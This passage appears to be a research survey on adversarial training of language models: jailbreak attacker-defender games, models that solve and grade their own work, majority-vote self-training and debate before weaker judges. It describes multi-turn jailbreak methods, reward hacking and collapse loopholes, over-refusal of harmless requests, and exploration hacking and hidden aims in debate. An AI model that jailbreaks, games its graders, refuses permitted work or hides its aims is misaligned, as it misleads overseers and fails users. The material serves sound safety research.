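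| Model and training | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Complied with harmless requests, WildJailbreak | Complied with harmless requests, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam without private reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame trained with GRPO | 1.5% | 45.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC without an attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
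| Qwen2.5-7B, full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Before training, both models complied with about 98% or more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. After training, the two versions with the lowest attack success in the table refused about half of them. A developer who checked only XSTest would have missed the problem in the first and fourth rows.

Over-refusal also varied between runs of what should be the same method. Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% compliance on WildJailbreak for Llama trained with the full Self-RedTeam method. Paulus and colleagues measured 72.8% after training their own version with the published code. Different judges or training settings may explain part of the difference, but a single reported run is not enough to rule out over-refusal.

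MAGIC tests whether training the attacker helps with this problem. It trains the attacker and defender as separate models, updating one for 15 steps while the other stays frozen. The attacker is first trained on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, so it starts out reasonably strong. Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that stayed frozen throughout. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against that defender 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC, but it complied with only 91.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests and 81.2% of those in XSTest.

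Training the attacker mainly reduced needless refusals in MAGIC and successful attacks in AdvGame. Both effects are plausible, because an attacker that keeps learning gets better at disguising harmful requests and at making harmless ones look suspicious, and the defender has to learn to tell the two apart.

### Attacks over several turns

A user can also approach a harmful goal gradually over a conversation. Wen and colleagues call MAGIC a multi-turn method, but for the multi-turn experiment they changed only the attacker's instructions, so that it could respond to earlier replies. They gave the attacker no extra supervised training on conversations. They then tested the defender with X-Teaming, an automated test that tries ten plans for each harmful goal.

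At least one plan succeeded for 94.9% of goals against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC. The success rates across all individual plans were 50.7%, 50.4% and 43.0%, respectively. MAGIC is a small improvement, but a persistent attacker would still usually succeed.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers for conversations. Their method, AdvGRPO, lets the attacker read each reply before writing its next message, for up to five turns. It rewards each message separately. If the first message draws a refusal and the third succeeds, the first gets almost no credit, whereas a single reward at the end would have credited both.

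The strongest attacker, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1, compared with 79.5% for a version limited to one message. It also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% against three models it had not trained against. Even without training, allowing several messages instead of one raised the model's success rate from about 33% to 60%. A rival method that plans all its messages in advance reached 84.5% on HarmBench and did slightly better on another set of goals. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of rewarding each turn.

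The advance was also mostly on the attacker's side. The defenders trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues faced only single-message attacks in training and in the reported tests. Training Qwen2.5-7B against the 14B attacker reduced attack success from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN. Compliance with harmless requests fell only from 95.6% to 93.6% on XSTest, but from 99.2% to 88.8% on WildJailbreak. Training against a 7B attacker instead produced a defender that was less robust but refused fewer harmless requests.

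If the attacker starts out weak, the defender disengages and deflects nearly everything, so Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the attacker alone. Average attack success on WildJailbreak over three runs was 21.8% with this step and 32.1% without it. The runs without it varied so much, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, that the size of the effect is uncertain.

AdvGRPO's attackers also settled on a narrow set of approaches, even during co-training. Two recent techniques for keeping a model's output varied didn't solve the problem. Co-training therefore doesn't guarantee the variety seen in Self-RedTeam. The narrow attacks may be why the defender did relatively poorly on DAN.

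Keeping old attacks can help with the related problem of forgetting. In *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, Li and Song (2027) retest earlier attacks after each update and keep training on those that still work. Their full method reduced an average measure of attack success to 8.8%, compared with 11.9% for the best existing defence. Removing the retained attacks made the measure 5.0% worse.

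### Can the test results be trusted?

A defender might learn to score well with its training judge without becoming safer. The best evidence against this comes from tests scored by judges that weren't used in training. AdvGame provides good evidence of this kind because GPT-4o judged its tests, while open Qwen and Llama models served as judges during training.

Self-RedTeam's improvement also partly holds when a different judge is used. For Qwen2.5-7B, Paulus and colleagues found that it roughly halved attack success on HarmBench but made no difference on DAN. Wen and colleagues, using a third judge, also found almost no improvement on DAN for this model. For Llama-3.1-8B, Paulus and colleagues found improvements on both tests, with attack success on DAN falling from 49.3% to 32.3%. Liu and colleagues offer further evidence from benchmarks with predefined labels, but it is weaker than it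 sounds because those labels describe the requests, and a classifier still has to label the model's responses.

MAGIC has the most serious problem with judges. Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward and also judged the main tests, where attack success on WildGuardTest fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o in a separate set of tests. Both judges appear to have assessed the same 320 plain requests from HarmBench:

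| Model | Attack success according to Qwen3Guard | Attack success according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The judges' ratings are similar for the original model but differ widely for the trained ones. MAGIC's defender looks several times safer when rated by Qwen3Guard, the judge used to train it. Reward hacking can't fully explain the gap, since Self-RedTeam didn't train with Qwen3Guard and shows a similar one. Differences in the test software may also contribute.

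The test attacks also need to differ from those used in training. HarmBench and DAN do this better than WildJailbreak, and attacks that adapt to the finished defender are better still. Against AdvGame's Qwen defender, two automated methods that write readable attacks succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, down from 45.0% and 48.8%. A method that uses the model's weights to find unreadable strings still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame only for readable attacks.

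This is good evidence that co-training can make small models more robust to single-message attacks, including some they have not seen. But it does not come from a worst-case test like the one that exposed KataGo's weaknesses. AdvGRPO's success against GPT-4.1 suggests that attackers trained against a defender that has finished training could be much stronger than the attacks in standard tests.

### Honesty and hidden aims

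Refusing to help with fraud is different from being honest. Suppose a parent asks the medicine adviser about a safe dose and it confidently gives a figure that is slightly too high. Unless the judge knows the right dose, the defender gets full reward, because the request is harmless and the reply isn't a refusal.

These papers provide little evidence about this kind of failure. Several report scores on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, and those scores barely changed. But a model that can pick out the true statement on this test might still give a user a false answer if that earned more reward.

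The game also rewards good behavior regardless of the reason for it, so a defender that refuses because it expects a test earns the same reward as one that would refuse anyway. Self-RedTeam deliberately doesn't score private reasoning. This avoids pressuring the model to disguise its reasoning, but it also means that the game neither detects nor discourages a hidden aim that doesn't affect the reply.

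A developer could adapt the game to test honesty by using questions with known answers and rewarding the attacker when the defender states something false. Testing for hidden aims would require the attacker to create a situation in which the defender acts on such an aim, and the judge to recognise that it has done so. None of these experiments tests whether a judge can recognise this.

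## Models that learn to solve and grade together

In the prover-verifier experiments, separate models learned to solve and to check. A developer can instead train one model to do both, so that the grader always practises on the solver's current mistakes. But the model is then rewarded both for its work and for grading that work, so it may gain by producing work that is easy to grade.

### V1: writing programs and comparing them

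In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs and then judge pairs of its own programs. They chose pairs because models tend to be too generous when they rate one program at a time. In one of their examples, a model gave 12 of its 16 programs the top score of 10 and selected one that was too slow to pass. When it compared programs in pairs, it selected a correct one.

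At each training step, the model writes four programs for a problem. A program earns 1 if it passes every test case and 0 if it doesn't. The model then reads two of the programs together and rates each from 1 to 10, and the training program rescales these ratings to scores between 0 and 1. The test cases also set the reward for grading. If *v* is the score and *y* is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, then each program in the pair contributes:

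1 − |*v* − *y*| if |*v* − *y*| is at most 0.2, and otherwise 0

The grading reward is the average of the two contributions. For example, if the model gives a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.3, it earns 0.9 and 0, for an average of 0.45. Lowering the second score to 0.1 would double its reward. Training maximises a weighted sum:

total objective = writing objective + λ × grading objective

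The cut-off at 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call the "safe bet" collapse, in which the verifier gives every program a middling score. Without the cut-off, a score of 0.5 always gets a reward of 0.5. If half the programs are correct, a verifier that can't yet tell which ones also averages 0.5 by guessing 0 or 1, so the reward doesn't favor guessing over the middling score. With the cut-off, a score of 0.5 gets no reward, while guessing still averages 0.5. However, the reward doesn't train the verifier to express uncertainty. If the verifier estimates that a program is 60% likely to be correct, a score of 1 maximizes its expected reward, just as it would at 99%.

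The "empty solution loop" can arise when the verifier trains on pairs of incorrect programs. If both programs are empty, the verifier can easily score them near 0 and collect almost the full reward. The generator loses little by writing nothing for a problem it would probably have failed. Singh and colleagues describe this as collusion between the generator and the verifier, although both are the same model.

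They blocked the loop by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program, so the model has to solve a problem before it can earn any reward for grading it. But this means the verifier gets no training on pairs where both programs are wrong, which are probably common on the hardest problems.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 24,000 programming problems and tested it on three benchmarks. The table gives its gains in percentage points.

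| Comparison | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single attempt, compared with RL on writing alone | +2.9 | +2.7 | +8.7 |
| Accuracy after choosing among 16 attempts, compared with co-training that rates programs one at a time | +6.5 | +6.8 | +7.3 |

Every method had eight outputs per problem. The model trained only to write used all eight for programs, while the co-trained model used four for programs and four for grading. The co-trained model still became the better programmer, with half as many attempts. In another comparison, the grader practised on programs that the model had written before training. This version did worse on all three benchmarks, which supports training a grader on the solver's current work.

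This is good evidence of better performance, because test cases determined the results. But it comes from one small model in a domain where programs can check the answers. The two collapses show that even there, a reward based on ground truth can fail if the model partly controls which questions it grades.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading proofs and criticisms

A proof has no test cases, and its reasoning can be wrong even when its conclusion is true. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek started with human judgments of proofs and gradually automated the judging.

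A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the expert's score. If it used the right format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its prediction and the expert's score.

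That reward left a loophole. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 and still earn full reward if the flaws it listed were imaginary. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward became:

format × score accuracy × quality of the criticisms

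The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier that measured this quality also supplied part of the reward, so this is weaker evidence than fresh grades from experts would be.

#### Rewarding a generator for admitting mistakes

When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of its reward:

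reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is the accuracy of the generator's predicted score multiplied by the quality of its criticisms. The next table shows the result when the format is correct and the criticisms are of the highest quality.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
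| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't find a proof does better by admitting it than by bluffing, much like an agent that gets credit for stopping.

However, "accurate" here means matching the verifier's assessment, so the reward encourages honesty only to the extent that the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, the generator receives 1.00 for calling the proof correct and at most 0.76 for pointing out the flaw.

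#### Replacing the human labels

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier writes several separate analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports a flaw, the model checks several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof receives that score. If no reported flaw holds up, the proof receives 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

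This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say that in quality checks, the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Repeated checks work well against random oversights. If a verifier misses a certain flaw half the time, and each attempt is independent, eight attempts will all miss it only 0.4% of the time. But if the verifier doesn't recognise some type of flaw at all, eight attempts are no better than one. A proof with that flaw is then labelled correct, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs with the same flaw.

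Experts graded the final system's competition proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. These results took a lot of computing power, because the system started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scores measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the automated labels contributed.

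### When a model's own majority vote sets the reward

Some methods train without labels from the start. The simplest method samples many answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. This can help at first because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 answers per question. For two of the three training sets, accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about the level that RL with true answers reached. For DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy peaked at about 75% of that level after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply. Training on one of the easier sets for more than two passes through the data led to the same collapse.

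The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the reward because its answers always match each other.

Other experiments found similar failures. *Co-rewarding* (2025) gives an example of a model trained on majority votes that reasoned correctly but answered "0", apparently because that answer was likely to match the majority. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), long training on majority votes or on the model's own confidence led to failures in every model except one specialised in mathematics, and that model also collapsed when trained on its own confidence.

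Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to limit the damage:

- They could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on 1% of the DAPO problems, for which they had the true answers.
- They could take the majority votes from the original model and keep them fixed throughout training. This was much more stable and reached similar accuracy, so updating the votes had brought little benefit.
- They could train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably.

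Early stopping requires a small amount of ground truth. Using fixed votes avoids this requirement but preserves the original model's mistakes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says that it is unsettled when label-free training works, and that some reported gains may come from contaminated data or from rewards that have little to do with correctness.

### Co-RL: using another model's vote

In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two models each answer the same question 12 times, and each is rewarded for matching the other's most common answer rather than its own. A model therefore can't raise its reward just by agreeing with itself. The models share no weights, and neither sees the true answer.

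Their mathematical analysis considers one question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. If a model trains on its own votes, it ends up always right when its initial probability of being right is above 1/2, and always wrong when it is below. For two models that train on each other's votes and learn at the same rate, the result depends on the sum of their probabilities:

- both end up right if *p*A + *p*B > 1
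- both end up wrong if *p*A + *p*B < 1

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, while model B has the opposite strengths. Training on its own votes would leave each model right on half the questions. If they trained on each other's votes instead, both would end up right every time, because their chances of being right add up to 1.1 on every question.

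The method can also spread mistakes. If A starts at 70% and B at 20%, A would have reached the right answer alone, but B's votes pull it toward the wrong one. If the two probabilities were spread evenly and independently between 0% and 100%, the gains and losses would cancel, and each model would end up right on half the questions whether or not they exchanged votes. Exchanging votes helps only if the model that is right tends to be further above 50% than the other is below it.

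In practice it did help. Yang and colleagues trained pairs of Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems, rewording the questions for one model in each pair so that the two models' errors would differ more. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks of mathematics, programming and science.

| Model | Before training | Own votes | Other model's votes | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
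| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

The differences in the last two columns are at most 1.9 points, and most of the benchmarks test skills other than the mathematics used in training, so these results don't show that votes are better than an answer key. The advantage over a model's own votes is more convincing. It held when Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation, and it grew late in training. By the end, the larger Qwen and Llama models were about 22 points more accurate on a mathematics test than versions trained on their own votes, which had deteriorated.

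Exchanging votes doesn't remove the incentive behind that collapse. If both models answered "0" to every question, both would get full reward, and neither could gain by changing alone. The mathematical analysis doesn't cover this possibility because it treats each question separately. The models didn't collapse in these experiments over two passes through the training problems, but they might with longer training.

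### When agreement is evidence of correctness

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions about whether two medicines are safe to take together, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. If they learned from the same misleading websites, they might both be wrong on 16%.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
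| Both right | 64% | 76% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 16% |
| Disagree | 32% | 8% |
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 94% | 83% |

Agreement between models is strong evidence that an answer is right if their errors are independent, but if their errors are correlated, it raises the chance of a right answer only slightly above the 80% accuracy of one model.

Now suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions and earns a reward for agreeing with the other. If their errors are independent, a fifth of each model's wrong answers are rewarded, compared with four fifths for a pair whose errors are strongly correlated. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The correlated pair also agrees more often, on 92% of questions compared with 68%, so a developer who treated agreement as a sign of quality would choose the pair whose training reinforces more errors.

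A common measure of error overlap subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

overlap = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement in the example is 68%, so the overlap is 0 for the independent pair and (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.75 for the correlated one.

Yang and colleagues measured this overlap on 500 mathematics problems before training. It was 0.31 to 0.42 for models from different families, and 0.51 to 0.58 for models from the same family or for two sets of answers from one model. Models from different families were therefore less alike, but far from independent. The method is most vulnerable when both models give the same wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B and a Llama model did this on 2.4% of problems. Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B did it on 4.4%, the same rate as two sets of answers from Qwen2.5-3B,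 so choosing a model from another company does not guarantee fewer shared errors.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a serious problem for AI oversight, because developers will rely on it most when models are too capable for people to check.

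Goel and colleagues also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although their true accuracies on a multiple-choice version of the test were 41% and 51%. The preference was weaker but remained after they controlled for accuracy. Strong models also gained less from a weak model's labels when the two were more alike. These are correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

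Later studies also found a lot of overlap:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. On one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly known link between them.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters.
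- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than other pairs.

The last finding seems to conflict with Co-RL's, but estimating a quantity is a different task from solving a mathematics problem, and how much the models' mistakes overlap may well depend on the subject. A developer who wants to train models on each other's answers should measure how often they make the same mistake on labelled questions in that subject. It would also make sense to repeat the measurement during training, since rewarding agreement can make the models more alike.

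### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision: judging open-ended research

Majority votes need short answers that a program can compare, so they don't work for research reports. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own judgment instead. Its method, MASS, trains by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. Although this isn't RL, it matters here too who chooses the examples.

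A single model, Qwen3.6-27B, fills every role. It writes a workflow, a plan that divides a research task among copies of itself and specifies what each copy must return. It carries out the plan, compares the result with its best so far, keeps the better one, and proposes a new plan. After settling on a workflow, it attempts the task 18 times and ranks the attempts by comparing them in pairs. The researchers then fine-tune the model on up to 15 of the best attempts, with the workflow removed from the instructions so that the model learns to organise the work without it. The fine-tuned model repeats the process.

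After two cycles, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original's on four research benchmarks. This ratio can rise because the model scores higher or because it uses fewer tokens. On MLR-Bench, a test of machine learning research, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40. On DSBench, a test of data science, it rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, so most of the efficiency gain there must have come from using fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, a change about as large as the variation between runs.

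GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the training loop, compared the new model's work with the original's on three held-out research tasks. They preferred the new model 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The model's agreement with their verdicts also rose from 73% to 93%, although its training examples had only shown it doing research.

Those outside judges can also be wrong, and the research on correlated errors suggests that all three models could overlook the same mistake in a report. The higher agreement might therefore reflect better judgment, shared preferences, or both. Expert reviews of a sample of the reports would help show which.

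The test also lasted only two cycles. The model's weights stay fixed while it selects examples, so each cycle resembles training on fixed votes, which was more stable than training on changing votes in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. But the updated model selects the examples for the next cycle, so its mistakes can still build up, though more slowly. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on their own changing votes also improved for hundreds of steps before they collapsed.

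## Debate before a weaker judge: Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments

A judge that is weaker than the model it grades will miss mistakes that the model itself could find. Debate training tries to help the judge by having one copy of the model propose an answer and another copy criticize it, after which the judge decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to find each flaw unaided, but it does have to tell real flaws from invented ones. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that debate training can reduce reward hacking, but that it fails badly if the length of the critic's output is not limited.

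### Why a lie might be easier to refute than to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and neither agent has to defend a falsehood, because each chooses its own answer. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, lying to the judge in front of a capable opponent is a losing strategy, and training should favour honesty.

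In one of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. The first agent suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known any of this, but can check the last statement. The debate follows a single line of argument and ignores everything else about Alaska and Bali. That is enough if both agents play well, because an agent with a better objection would have used it.

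Another example shows how much work this can save. Suppose an agent claims there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the two halves of the range, and the agent says 95 and 74. The opponent knows the second count should be 73, so it challenges that half, and the agent has to divide it again. After about ten divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 divisions.

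Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge with limited computing power who checks one agent's answer can solve problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof. If two agents debate perfectly, the same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger than NP and includes perfect play in many board games.

They also tried a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest agent won 88.9% of games. When the liar could change its answer, the honest agent won only 74.4%. Both agents chose pixels by searching ahead with full access to the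 judge, so the experiment tested the game itself, not whether training would find good strategies.

Irving and colleagues worried that, during training, people might believe whatever they want to hear. They also worried that agents might become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying again. Rewarding both agents for seeming honest wouldn't help, because the agents could then agree on consistent lies. Irving and colleagues suggested keeping each statement short to make the judge harder to manipulate. This precaution turned out to matter a great deal in the Google DeepMind experiments.

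### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The opponent in the prime-counting example has to know which half of the count is wrong. The original theory assumed that agents had unlimited computing power, so the opponent always knew, but real models have limited computing power and don't always know.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take impossibly long. A dishonest agent claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. Its opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which. If it guesses wrong, it challenges a true claim and loses.

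Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, one that both agents know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw. Such arguments also arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone designing them.

One solution is to make the honest agent's job easier. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest agent can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest agent that uses far more. But the agents have to write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large change to a program, that would mean explaining why every piece of the code works.

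Prover-estimator debate avoids this by letting the opponent express uncertainty. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely the answer is to be true.
2. The prover divides its argument into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of them being true or false.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
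4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover earns reward when the estimator's probabilities are wrong in the direction the prover predicted, and the estimator loses the same amount. Probabilities count as wrong in the middle rounds if they are inconsistent with the estimator's own later probabilities, and in the last round if they disagree with the human judge.

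In the prime-number case, the estimator can assign a probability of 0 to the conclusion and 90% to each of the ten subclaims. Suppose the prover picks a subclaim that a person could check at once and challenges the 90% as too low. The prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. A prover that can't tell which subclaim is false will pick a true one nine times out of ten, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and the estimator defeats the argument without finding the flaw.

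#### What the proof assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the correct answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Neither condition is necessary for catching a dishonest prover. When the conditions aren't met, the protocol may reject a true answer, but the prover still gains no advantage by giving a false one.

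Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so if each has an equal chance of being wrong, the conclusion is safe until that chance reaches at least 25%. The paper gives this argument a stability factor of 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a factor of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the proof fail if exactly one step is always wrong.

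The factor also affects how many debates training needs before the rewards become informative. That number grows roughly as the factor raised to the number of rounds, so with three rounds it is on the order of 64 for the drug argument and a million for the proof. The limit on the estimator's computation also includes a term of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This term is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide its argument into only a few parts at a time.

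Long mathematical proofs are therefore a poor fit for debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong on any particular one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the first version of their theory defined stability.

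In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first complete test of the protocol with language models trained by RL. They encountered problems even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### What a safety case needs from training

A good protocol is only part of what a developer would need. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the rest. In a safety case, a developer gives reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by faking results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

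1. Debate training has come close to an equilibrium.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives bad answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training while the agent is in use keeps that share small.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

The first claim could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might never use a certain kind of counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The rewards would look stable, and the developer would wrongly conclude that training had reached equilibrium.

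One test that Buhl and colleagues suggest is to freeze the generator and keep training the critic against it. If its reward hardly falls, the generator probably wasn't relying on a weak critic. A similar test exposed KataGo's weaknesses. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have instead tried to build models that hold back in debates on some topics but not others, so that researchers have known cases to study.

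The second claim requires human judges who are reliable enough on the small questions that reach them, and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. The third and fourth limit where the argument applies. In the proposed setting, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours in an isolated data centre and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre, so a few bad answers shouldn't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind.

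### From winning debates to better answers

Until recently there was little evidence about what debate training does to language models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early positive result. The models debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. As the models got better at winning, the judge became slightly but significantly more accurate.

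Training a single model to argue for an assigned answer was less useful. Arnesen and colleagues say this is because the judge never learned how strong the other answer was, couldn't compare the arguments side by side, and was easier to exploit with no opponent to object.

The debaters in that experiment had to defend assigned answers, which were wrong half the time. The results therefore show that debate can help a judge choose between two given answers, but they don't show whether a model trained this way gives better answers itself. Developers care more about the second question because the finished model will usually answer users without a debate.

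### How Google DeepMind set up the experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate before a weaker judge on competition mathematics. The policy was a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. Both are old models by late 2026. The judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

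The policy played both generator and critic, with different instructions for each. They compared four versions:

| Version | What the judge reads | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | The solution | The judge's votes |
| Debate | The solution and a critique | The judge's votes |
| Debate with rebuttal | The solution, a critique and the generator's reply | The judge's votes |
| RLVR | No judge | The answer key |

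In the versions with a judge, the judge voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was correct. The generator's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes went to the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to 1, the best strategies are the same as in a zero-sum game.

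Each player could reason before writing its visible text, and neither the judge nor the other player saw this reasoning. The critic could therefore work through the whole problem before deciding what to say. Critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. Rebuttals also had a limit, but solutions did not.

For each training example, the program picked one turn at random, generated several alternatives for that turn, and played each debate to the end. The update used only the chosen turn. Each critique was therefore compared with other critiques of the same solution, which made it easier to tell whether a critique did well because it was good or because the solution was easy to criticize. About half of each batch trained the generator and half trained the critic.

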